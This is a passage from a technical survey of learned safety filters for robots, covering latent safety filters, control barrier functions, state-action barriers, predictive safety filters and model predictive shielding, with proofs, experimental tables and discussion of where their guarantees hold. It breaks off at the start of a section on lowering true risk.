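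In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn a convex safe set into a barrier function by measuring how much the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. Engineers can compute such sets reliably, but filters based on them usually act only at the edge. With the barrier function, a single parameter controls how strongly the filter intervenes. The team also trains a faster approximation for use when computing power is limited, but their guarantees apply only to the exact version.

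### Latent safety filters

Nakamura and colleagues applied reachability to failures that are easy to see but hard to specify, such as spilling. Their *latent safety filter* works on the internal representation of a world model. People label camera images by whether they show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels becomes the margin function. Reinforcement learning then finds the discounted value function and a fallback policy entirely within the world model's predictions, so this training causes no further spills on the real robot. At run time, the filter predicts the next internal state and switches to the fallback policy if that state's value is too low.

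The first of their three tasks was a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, for which they could compute the exact answer on a grid. Using camera images and the car's heading, the learned monitor separated safe from unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.987 for a version that received the true position. The monitor wrongly rated only 0.3 per cent of all states as safe. They then started the car in 250 states from which the exact reachability controller can always avoid the obstacle. The learned fallback avoided it from 240, so it failed in 4 per cent of cases even though the problem was small and the monitor was very accurate.

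The second task compared a reachability filter with one that used a risk critic of the kind introduced in *Learning to be Safe*. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to push and tilt but not topple. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier. The table shows the results for 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely (%) | Toppled a block (%) | Did not finish (%) |
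|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The difference between 28 and 20 per cent is only four runs, which is weak evidence that reachability prevents more failures. There is clearer evidence that the risk critic is sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold stopped the arm from finishing most attempts, and failures still occurred in 22 per cent of runs.

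In the third task, a real arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The nominal policy imitated demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed to prevent spills. When the bag was open, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, a 63.6 per cent reduction in failures, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. The filter also did not hamper a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

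The exact theory would guarantee no failures from any state where safety is still possible. Nakamura and colleagues say their trained version has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contribute to a wrong decision. Even a perfect solution would be safe only according to the world model's predictions. When they replayed a dangerous lift with other sweets, the filter worked with new colours of Skittles bag but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags move differently.

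### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

Once a switching filter's fallback takes over, the task no longer influences the actions. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues tried to replace switching with smooth barrier corrections but found the learned value functions unsuitable.

The classifier is trained to give clearly positive scores to safe states and clearly negative scores to failures, so its output is nearly flat on both sides and drops steeply in between. The value function is the worst future score, so it is nearly flat too. A switching filter can still work because it only checks a threshold, but a barrier filter has to compare actions while the robot is still safe, and they all receive almost the same high score until the last moment. This happened in a simulated car task even when the value function was computed with a perfect model.

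They support the diagnosis with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest slope it has anywhere. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the constants of the margin and the discounted value. Let $L_f$ be the largest factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step under the same action. If $\gamma L_f<1$, then

$$L_V\ \le\ L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}$$

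To prove it, take two nearby states. Either their values differ by no more than their margins do, or the difference comes partly from the next states, which are at most $L_f$ times as far apart. The second case gives $L_V\le(1-\gamma)L_\ell+\gamma L_f L_V$, and solving for $L_V$ gives the second term.

The paper's conclusion goes slightly beyond its theorem, which gives only an upper bound. The theorem shows that a gentle margin function leads to a gentle value function, but not that a steep margin function must lead to a steep value function. The evidence for the second claim comes from the plots for the car. With the discount factor of 0.995 that the team used on a real arm, the theorem also requires that the distance between two states grow by at most 0.5 per cent per step. Contact between a gripper and a bag can easily break this limit, and Nakamura and colleagues concede that world models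 may not satisfy the assumptions.

Their remedy, LatentCBF, adds a *gradient penalty* to the classifier's training:

$$\lambda_w\big(\mathbb E[\ell(z^-)]-\mathbb E[\ell(z^+)]\big)+\lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla\ell(\hat z)\rVert-\beta\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term raises the margin of safe states $z^+$ above that of failed states $z^-$. The second keeps the slope close to a small target $\beta$ at random points $\hat z$ between safe and failed examples. A third term keeps the sign correct. The method needs no labels beyond the original "failed" and "not failed". In the simulated car task, it cut the largest single-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 with no loss of accuracy.

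The second reason is that the critic normally learns from the fallback policy's cautious actions and rarely sees the nominal policy's actions, which the filter has to judge. LatentCBF therefore trains the critic on equal shares of actions from both policies. Without this mixture, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20 per cent of trials in which it tried to lift the bag dangerously.

### Smooth corrections on a real arm

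At run time, LatentCBF requires

$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,\pi_{\text{safe}}(z))-\epsilon\big)$$

so the chosen action must preserve a fraction $\alpha$ of the safety that the fallback $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ could achieve. The filter doesn't follow gradients. In discrete time the problem is not a quadratic program, and a descent method could get stuck. Instead, the filter samples thousands of actions, discards those that break the constraint, and executes the remaining one closest to the nominal action. Checking 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds. If none passes, the fallback takes over.

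In the car task, the LatentCBF barrier filter changed the steering by 1.1 on average, 45 per cent less than a switching filter with the same value function. Without the gradient penalty, the reduction was 13 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the penalty made the switching filter more intrusive, raising its average change from 1.5 to 2.0.

The results with the Skittles bag are easier to interpret. The nominal policy had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, and each method had 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

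| Filter | Spilled (%) | Stalled (%) | Lifted safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the doubled completion rate reflects greater usefulness but no improvement in safety. LatentCBF steered the arm from a dangerous grasp to a safe one, while the other two held it back. LatentCBF's stalls all came from one starting position, where it sometimes pushed the policy into situations the policy had not trained for. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for this system either.

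### Learning the quadratic program from data

Continuous-time barrier filters keep the convenient quadratic program, but they need the dynamics to write down its constraint. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, learn the constraint from recorded transitions instead. They assume only that the action enters the dynamics linearly and that the robot can measure its safety margin. One network estimates the safety value $v(s)$ and another estimates how fast the value changes under each action. The filter solves

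$$\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(s)^{\top}a-\max_{a'\in\mathcal A}w(s)^{\top}a'+b(s)+k\,v(s)\ \ge\ 0$$

The vector $w(s)$ describes how strongly each component of the action raises the value, and $b(s)$ is the best rate of change any action can achieve. This slope has its own training target, unlike in filters that differentiate a critic trained only to predict values.

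At the best available action, the first two terms cancel and the constraint becomes $b(s)+k\,v(s)\ge 0$. For the exact undiscounted value, $b(s)$ is never negative in a safe state, so the program always has a solution there. Discounting makes $b(s)$ slightly negative in many states, so the program can have no solution near the edge of the safe set. Kim and Kim reduce the discounting gradually during training.

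The convergence theorems show that if the slope estimate stays fixed, each exact update brings the value closer to a unique solution, and that the same holds for the slope if the value stays fixed. Training changes both networks at once, with approximate updates, so the theorems support the algorithm's design but don't prove that it converges. The guaranteed progress per update also shrinks to almost nothing as the discount factor approaches 1.

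In simulation, the learned value closely matched the exact one for a mass that had to stay within set limits. Across a million calls after training, the quadratic program always had a solution for this system and two kinds of pendulum. For a one-legged hopping robot, whose ground contacts violate the theory's assumptions, it had no solution in 0.23 per cent of calls. When there is no solution, the filter takes the action that raises the estimated value fastest. Having a solution doesn't prove safety, because the constraint itself is learned. Kim and Kim also trained policies for the double pendulum and the hopper with the filter in place. The filter greatly reduced failures during training, while a switching version did much worse.

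### State-action barriers and room for error

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, go furthest in connecting the proof to the trained network. Their certificate $Q(s,a)$ scores a state and an action together. With the sign chosen so that high scores are good, it comes with a safe set and has three properties:

- The safe set is not empty and contains no failures.
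- In every safe state, some allowed action has $Q(s,a)\ge 0$.
- Any allowed action with $Q(s,a)\ge 0$ leads from a safe state to another safe state.

The second property guarantees that an action exists, and the third guarantees that this action keeps the robot in the set, where the second property applies again, so the set is forward invariant. Given a barrier function $h$ and a model $f$, $Q(s,a)=h(f(s,a))$ is such a certificate. The designer can also make the learned $Q$ quadratic in the action, with a shape that keeps the filter's optimisation problem convex.

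To allow for learning errors, training uses a stricter target: from every safe state, some action must reach a next state with $h$ at least $\lambda$, not just zero. Suppose the network $\hat Q$ is never wrong by more than $\Delta$, and the filter accepts actions with $\hat Q(s,a)\ge\lambda-\Delta$. An action whose true score is at least $\lambda$ passes this test, so the filter always finds a solution. Any action that passes has a true score of at least $\lambda-2\Delta$, which is non-negative if $\Delta\le\lambda/2$. The proof therefore covers the trained network, provided that the error bound holds for every relevant state and action and that the model is exact. An extension allows for a bounded model error by using a larger $\lambda$.

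*State-action control barrier functions* (2023), the preprint of this paper, tests the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls. All 551 starting states were safe but close to the edge of the safe set. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation for three nominal controllers: a network that imitates MPC, a reinforcement-learning policy, and a classical linear controller.

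| Filter | Imitated MPC | Reinforcement learning | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 36.7 | 57.0 |
| Learned ordinary barrier | 63.5 | 39.9 | 57.2 |
| Quadratic state-action barrier, no allowance for error | 70.1 | 47.2 | 65.5 |
| Quadratic, stricter target | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrestricted network, stricter target | 96.9 | 92.2 | 94.6 |

In the second row, a network trained to approximate a barrier function was hardly better than no filter, because small errors matter most at the edge of the safe set. The unrestricted network in the last row can represent the certificate more accurately, but the solver often failed to find the best action. Both results come from a system with two state variables and one action, for which the team could generate accurate training targets from a known model.

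*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, removes the need for a model. One version learns from the trajectories of an expert controller that is safe in some region. If the learned functions violate the required inequalities by at most $\varepsilon$, the designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the original safety limits by $2\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$ and loosening the filter's threshold. For a simulated car among four obstacles, the team chose $\alpha=0.1$ and found violations of at most $\varepsilon=0.083$ across the training samples. The formula then requires tightening the limits by about 0.18, and they used 0.2. Because they checked only samples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

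A second version needs no expert and learns the reachability value by reinforcement learning. In the car example it found a larger safe set, but it has no guarantee. The undiscounted reachability equation corresponds to $\alpha=1$, where the required margin becomes infinite. Its updates don't shrink errors, so a learning error could grow without limit. Both versions need recorded transitions from unsafe states. He, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data will inevitably violate the safety limits, and suggest collecting it in a simulator, which again leaves a gap between the simulated and real robot.

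## The case for planning over a horizon with model predictive control

A barrier function or reachability value protects a robot only if it is correct for every state the robot might enter, and engineers have to compute it in advance. Supporters of model predictive control let the filter do this work at run time, for only the robot's current state. Because they treat safety as a property of whole trajectories, they want the filter to find a complete sequence of later actions that avoids a failure before it lets an action through. That sequence also serves as an emergency plan.

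### One control cycle

MPC can run a robot by itself, without a trained policy. Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues, in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, use it to steer a simulated arm with bendable links. In the notation of the earlier sections, such a controller solves a problem of this form at every step:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}q(s_i,a_i)+q_N(s_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\quad a_i\in\mathcal A,\quad s_i\notin\mathcal F,\quad s_N\in\mathcal T$$

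The function $q$ measures how far a state is from the goal and how much effort an action takes, and $q_N$ estimates the cost of everything beyond the horizon. The controller measures the current state $s_0$ before making each new plan, so it can correct for errors in the last prediction.

Wabersich and Zeilinger turn this controller into a filter by replacing the objective with $\lVert a_0-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert$. Because the trained policy pursues the goal, the planner only has to find a safe way to continue after the first action. They consider this generally easier than finding a plan that performs the task well. If the dynamics and limits are linear, the filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this quadratic program to build a learned filter.

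Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.6 metres from a line it must not cross. The filter plans fifteen steps of 0.1 seconds, and the terminal set consists of standing still. The policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5. After that step, the robot would be just under 0.50 metres from the line but would need about 0.55 metres to stop, so no safe plan begins with this action. The closest action that allows a safe plan is an acceleration of zero. In this plan, the robot coasts for 0.1 metres, brakes fully for ten steps and stops exactly at the line. The filter executes the coasting step and plans again, and full braking is now the only safe option.

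### Why a plan will exist at the next step

A safe plan now is of little use if the filter might fail to find one a moment later. The MPC argument that rules this out assumes a *terminal controller* $\kappa$. From any state in the terminal set, which contains no failures, $\kappa$ chooses actions that are within the motors' limits and keep the robot in the set.

Suppose the filter has found actions $a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}$ that lead through the states $s_1,\dots,s_N$. The robot executes $a_0$ and, if the model is exact, arrives in $s_1$. A candidate for the next plan is then

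$$a_1,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ a_{N-1},\ \kappa(s_N)$$

The first $N-1$ of these actions lead through states that the filter has already checked, and end in $s_N$. Since $s_N$ is in the terminal set, the last action is allowed and leads to another state in the set. The candidate therefore satisfies every constraint. The same argument applies at every later step, so a solution at the start guarantees one at every step, a property called recursive feasibility. In the example, the candidate is to brake for ten steps and stand still for five.

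The filter doesn't have to follow the candidate plan, and it usually finds one closer to the policy's proposed action. The proof also doesn't require the plan to be optimal, so a solver that runs out of time can return any valid plan without endangering the robot.

The states from which a plan exists form an invariant set, although no one writes it down explicitly. Didier and Zeilinger (2024) point out in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* that this set always contains the terminal set and that a longer horizon can make up for a small terminal set. The delivery robot, which could not stop from 2 metres per second within ten steps, can do so within twenty.

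Wabersich and Zeilinger make a weaker assumption. Their terminal controller must keep the robot safe once it reaches the terminal set, but the robot may leave the set again. The appended action may therefore take the robot outside the terminal set, and the problem may have no solution over the full horizon. In that case, their filter solves the problem again with $N-1$ steps, for which the rest of the old plan is a solution. If necessary, it continues with $N-2$ steps and so on, until the robot reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. Even with a shortened horizon, the filter chooses the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, and it returns to the full horizon as soon as it finds a full-length plan.

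### Leaving room for model errors

The shifted plan works only if the robot ends up where the model predicted. With a learned model it ends up somewhere nearby, and a plan that passes close to an obstacle may no longer be safe from there. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the constraints more and more along the plan. If a limit reads $g(s)\le 1$, the plan must satisfy

$$g(s_i)\le 1-\epsilon_i,\qquad \epsilon_i=\epsilon\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{\,i-1})$$

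The number $r < 1$ describes how well feedback can pull the robot back towards a planned path. At every step, the gap between the robot and the path must shrink to at most $r$ times its previous size.

The amounts $\epsilon_i$ are chosen to make the shifted plan work again. After one step, the robot is slightly off the old plan. If it tracked that plan from its new position, the gap would shrink like $r^i$. With a sufficiently small model error, this gap changes $g$ by at most $\epsilon r^i$. The old plan satisfied $g\le 1-\epsilon_{i+1}$ at the corresponding state, so the new one satisfies

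$$g\ \le\ 1-\epsilon_{i+1}+\epsilon r^i\ =\ 1-\epsilon_i$$

which is exactly what the filter requires at step $i$. The same reasoning covers the action limits and the terminal set. Engineers don't need to build the tracking controller, because the proof only requires that one exists.

The tightening can make the filter much more conservative. In their test, Wabersich and Zeilinger used $r\approx 0.995$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ over 20 steps, which reduces a limit of 1 to 0.98 one step ahead and to about 0.62 at the end of the plan.

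When the model is estimated statistically, its error bounds hold only with some probability $p$, and so does the guarantee. The theorem states that for every tightening $\epsilon>0$ there is a tolerable model error. If all errors stay within it with probability at least $p$, and the filter finds a plan at the start, then the robot respects every limit at every step with probability at least $p$. The last step of the proof applies the deterministic argument whenever all errors stay within the bound, which happens with probability at least $p$.

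This probability covers the entire run, so the guarantee is much stronger than one for each step. A robot with an independent 99 per cent chance of staying safe at each step would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. But the assumption is also strong. Wabersich and Zeilinger meet it with a model whose only unknowns are a fixed set of parameters. A region that contains the true parameters with 99 per cent probability bounds the model's error for all states and actions at once, so the risk doesn't grow with time. The filter also confines its plans to states and actions where this bound is small. The policy can still explore, but only where the filter can plan a return within those limits.

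The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience, the policy had learned the swing-up without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the limits.

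The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. The model was a Bayesian regression on the first, third and fifth powers of the angle, the speed and the torque, but the effect of gravity on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, warn that the error bounds of such a regression are overconfident when the chosen functions don't match the real dynamics. Wabersich and Zeilinger also chose the amount of tightening by trial and error in simulation instead of deriving it from the proof.

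### A terminal set for a racing car

For a racing car, stopping within the horizon would be a very restrictive way to end every plan. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, used a different ending for a real 1:28-scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide: driving along the centre line at constant speed. Requiring every plan to end in exactly that motion would again be too strict, so they computed a region around it from which a simple controller can always bring the car back to the line:

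1. They described the car relative to the track, by its sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, its forward and sideways speeds and its rate of turning. For each curvature of the track, they calculated the steady motion that follows the centre line.
2. They linearised the car's dynamics around this motion at 21 curvatures, from the tightest left turn to the tightest right turn.
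3. They solved a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices, for a single linear controller and the largest ellipsoid $x^{\top}Px\le 1$, where $x$ is the deviation from the steady motion. At all 21 curvatures, the controller had to reduce $x^{\top}Px$ at every step while respecting the edges of the track and the limits of the motors.
4. They searched for a state inside the ellipsoid from which the full nonlinear model would leave it. Had they found one, they would have shrunk the ellipsoid and searched again.

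A thousand searches from random starting points found no such state. This is good evidence that the set is invariant, but not proof, because each search can get stuck before it reaches the worst case. The check also assumes constant curvature, but the track's curvature changes abruptly where a straight meets a bend. Tearle and colleagues concede that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold there, but found that the controller handles the change in practice.

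The filter planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead 80 times a second. In one test, a person drove with a joystick and, after a while, deliberately failed to steer around corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track. In another test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert MPC racing controller while driving the real car. At first the filter repeatedly had to stop it from cutting corners, but after a few rounds of training it needed almost no major corrections. Tearle and colleagues plot individual runs but report no failure rate, and the network learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

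The implementation also departed from the theory. To make sure that the solver always returned a plan, Tearle and colleagues turned the track edges and the terminal set into soft constraints, which the plan may violate for a large penalty. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) explains that this widely used remedy loses the guarantee because the plan may end outside the terminal set, and the robot may later have no safe way to continue. The same paper notes that numerical approximations of a safe set are generally not invariant, so a learned terminal set does not by itself restore recursive feasibility.

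Other robots can use simpler terminal sets, but these also have weaknesses. Mamedov and colleagues require their flexible arm to end each plan with zero velocity. A rigid arm can stay at rest in that position, but a bent flexible link may stop only for an instant before it springs back, so the set is not strictly invariant. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) builds a set from a sample of models consistent with the data. The shifted-plan argument then holds with a chosen confidence, and the paper also provides a smaller set for which it holds with certainty. In places the robot has never seen, the set must also fit the obstacles there. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies building such a set at run time as the main difficulty.

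### Checking a single backup policy

*Model predictive shielding* simulates a backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The designer supplies the backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and calls a state *recoverable* if the policy reaches a safe resting state from there within $N$ steps. At each control step, the shield predicts the state that would follow the trained policy's action and simulates the backup policy from that state. If the state is recoverable, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy. Since the backup policy leads from one recoverable state to another, a robot that starts in a recoverable state stays safe.

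Checking whether a backup policy can keep the robot safe after an action requires no optimisation, but the shield checks only one continuation. If the backup policy brakes in a straight line, the shield rejects an action that leaves the robot too close to an obstacle to stop, even if the robot could still swerve past it. The backup policy also does not account for the task. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues observed in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that robots can get stuck as a result. The learned policy steers the robot straight for the goal, the shield stops it at an obstacle, and the same thing happens on the next attempt.

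Their dynamic version keeps the recoverability test but plans the recovery. When the shield rejects an action, a tree search looks for the sequence that solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\ \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)\quad\text{subject to every } s_i \text{ being recoverable}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $Q$ is the policy's own estimate of the reward still to come. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, and falls back on the original backup policy if the search finds nothing. During training, the policy also learns from the recovery actions and receives a penalty each time it triggers the shield.

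Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. The dynamic version intervened 76 per cent less often and, by their account, earned 29 per cent higher returns. (The returns in their table suggest that the older method earned 29 per cent less, which would make the new method's returns about 40 per cent higher.) The gains varied widely between tasks, as these four show:

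| Task | Interventions per episode, original | Dynamic | Return, original | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rotating gate, robot accelerates in any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating gates, same robot | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating gates, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

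By the end of training, most robots with the original shield could not get past the first of the two thick gates. Three standard learning methods without a shield did even worse on the eight tasks with moving obstacles. They learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal, and their returns were negative on every one of these tasks.

A theorem in the paper bounds how much reward the planned recovery loses relative to the best possible recovery. If the search has unlimited samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the planning horizon. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the experiments' five-step horizon, $\gamma^n$ is about 0.95, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. The results are better evidence that a short search combined with a learned value estimate is enough for tasks like these.

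The safety proof assumes a perfect, deterministic model of the robot and its surroundings. Real robots need an allowance for error, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) provides by predicting a region of possible states at each step. A state passes only if the backup policy brings the robot back to a known invariant set with high probability. All of these shields still require knowing some safe states beforehand, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out.

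### Planning with neural networks

Neural networks can model dynamics that engineers can't write down, but they make it harder to plan and to bound the model's error. In *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, Chen, Chee and colleagues replace the network with a linear model that is valid only near the expected path. The filter first predicts where the policy would take the system. Around each predicted point, a neural network verification program computes two linear functions that are guaranteed to enclose the network's output. The filter then plans with the average of the two and treats the remaining error as a bounded disturbance.

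For a network with one input $z$, the bounds near a positive point might be $0.9z-0.05$ and $1.1z+0.05$. The filter would plan with $z$ and allow for an error of up to $0.1z+0.05$. A wider region gives the planner more freedom but loosens the bounds. The resulting planning problem is a quadratic program, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The verified bounds describe the network, which may not match the real system. Chen and colleagues account for the mismatch with a separate disturbance and assume a limit on its size. They also have no terminal set, so they use soft constraints, and the filter certifies the next $T$ steps only when its plan violates none of them. On a simulated pendulum, a conventional controller broke the limits at 12 to 27 per cent of time steps, depending on the test. It never broke them with the filter, although the filter often could not certify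 the next $T$ steps even while the pendulum was safe.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address a danger that comes from planning itself. A planner that searches for safe trajectories may settle on one that looks safe only because the model is wrong there. Their filter therefore trains several networks, each of which predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in it. For each state component, it compares the noise with the networks' disagreement:

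$$G=\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{variance between the networks}}$$

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between the networks is 0.01, $G$ is 0.8. The filter rejects any plan that passes through states and actions where the average $G$ is below a threshold. It also surrounds each predicted state in the plan with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the effects of noise and linearisation, and requires the whole ellipsoid to stay within the limits.

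In standard benchmarks, the method made exploration considerably safer than earlier filters that planned with neural networks, and the policies performed about as well as they did without a filter. But Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method, and their proof assumes that the networks' predictions are accurate on average wherever they agree. This assumption can fail because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

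A third approach does much of the planning during training. In *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics*, Viljoen, Shaw Cortez and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a simulated quadcopter by simulating many flights and differentiating the MPC cost through the dynamics to the policy's weights. The policy learns to output the first action of a good plan directly. Because this training doesn't guarantee safety, they added a filter and built its safe set from the training flights. They kept the flights that reached the target without breaking a limit and took the convex hull of their states, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The space around an obstacle is not convex, so for a cylindrical obstacle they formed a second hull from the distance to the cylinder and the speed away from it.

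While the quadcopter is inside the safe set, the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. Outside it, the filter solves an MPC problem to find small corrections that lead back in. When Viljoen and colleagues started the quadcopter at 2.25 metres per second straight towards the cylinder, a situation absent from training, the policy crashed on its own but flew around the cylinder with the filter. The filter hardly acted in the normal navigation task. Viljoen and colleagues state that safety is not guaranteed, because the filter uses only a flat approximation of the nearest part of the safe set's boundary. A convex hull can also include unsafe states that lie between safe ones.

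### Compressing the horizon into a function

All the planning filters have to solve or simulate something over many steps while the robot is moving. Didier and Zeilinger do the planning beforehand and train a network to remember the result. They begin with a *predictive control barrier function*, which measures the least amount by which any plan from a state must exceed its limits:

$$h(s)=\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1},\,\xi}\ \Big(w\,\xi_N+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\lVert\xi_i\rVert\Big)$$

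Here $\xi_i\ge 0$ is the excess at step $i$, $\xi_N$ is the excess over the terminal condition, and $w$ is a large weight. The value is zero if a safe plan exists and positive otherwise. Low values are therefore good, the reverse of the convention in the previous section. Earlier work had proved that $h$ is a barrier function, so if a gust or a model error pushes the robot out of the safe set, reducing $h$ step by step brings it back. An ordinary predictive filter with hard constraints has no solution in that situation.

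Computing $h$ exactly means solving one planning problem to find the smallest excess and a second to find the action closest to the policy's. Didier and Zeilinger instead calculate $h$ for many states in advance and train a network $\hat h$ on the results. At run time, the filter predicts a single step. If $\hat h(f(s,a^{\text{nom}}))\le 0$, the policy's action passes after one evaluation of the network. Otherwise, the filter works out the greatest improvement that any action can achieve,

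$$D(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\big[\hat h(s)-\hat h(f(s,a))\big]$$

and chooses the action closest to the policy's that achieves a set fraction of it. If $\hat h$ is 0.4 and the best action would lower it to 0.1, a fraction of one half requires a next value of at most 0.25. When every action makes matters worse, the filter takes the one that does the least harm. The problem therefore always has a solution, however inaccurate the network is.

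They trained a network to predict the value $h$, which changes continuously and is therefore easier to learn than the corrected action, which can jump, for instance from steering left around an obstacle to steering right. But $h$ is zero throughout the safe set, so a slight overestimate there would trigger a needless correction. Didier and Zeilinger remove this problem by training on negative values inside the safe set, which measure how much room the best plan leaves.

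Didier and Zeilinger's filter guarantees *input-to-state stability*, which means the robot returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set that grows with the network's errors and the disturbances. The robot can therefore still break a limit. The state-action barriers of He, Shi and colleagues guarantee no violations as long as the learning error stays below a fixed bound. Above that bound, their filter may find no allowed action, while Didier and Zeilinger's continues to push the robot back towards safety.

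At run time, the approximate function does much the same job as a safety critic. But a critic's training targets usually depend on its own estimates, whereas each value of $h$ used to train the approximate function comes from a solved planning problem with a known safe ending. Those values are only as accurate as the dynamics model used to compute them.

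## What a one-step correction guarantees and what it does not

A filter that corrects only the current action relies on the function it evaluates to account for what happens later. That function may be a safety critic, a barrier function or a network trained on planned trajectories. Four guarantees are possible for such a correction, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Condition |
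|---|---|
| Predicted risk falls | The gradient step is small enough for the curvature of the predicted risk |
| True risk falls | The predicted drop is more than twice the largest prediction error |
| The corrected action misses a limit by no more than a known amount | The designer has a bound on the curvature |
| The robot stays safe for ever | Every action meets the limit exactly, and some action within the actuator limits can always do so |

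### Lowering the predicted risk

Let $\hat R(a)$ be the predicted risk of action $a$ in the current state. Suppose that between any two actions its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The *descent lemma*, a standard result in optimisation, then gives

$$\hat R(a+\Delta)\ \le\ \hat R(a)+\nabla\hat R(a)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the tangent, and the last is the most that curvature can add. For a gradient step, $\Delta=-\eta\nabla\hat R(a)$, so

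$$\hat R\big(a-\eta\nabla\hat R(a)\big)\ \le\ \hat R(a)-\eta\Big(1-\tfrac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla\hat R(a)\rVert^2$$

The bracket is positive whenever $\eta<2/L$. Any such step lowers the predicted risk, unless the gradient is already zero.

In the earlier example, where the predicted risk is $5(a-0.2)^2$ and $L=10$, a proposed action of 0.5 has a predicted risk of 0.45. A correction with step size $\eta=0.05$ lowers it to 0.11. At $\eta=0.2$, which is exactly $2/L$, the corrected action lands on the other side of the minimum with the same predicted risk, and at $\eta=0.25$ the predicted risk rises to 1.01.

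Clipping the corrected action to the motors' limits preserves the guarantee, but the predicted risk may then not drop at all, for instance when the brakes are already fully on.

Designers rarely know $L$. A network built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, has kinks where the slope jumps, so it has no finite $L$. The normalised step in Zhang and colleagues' Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) doesn't satisfy the condition either. It always changes the largest component by 0.05, so its effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks. In the example, the next step would move an action less than 0.025 from the minimum further away. This only matters if the risk at the minimum is still above the threshold, because USL otherwise stops.

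### Lowering the true risk

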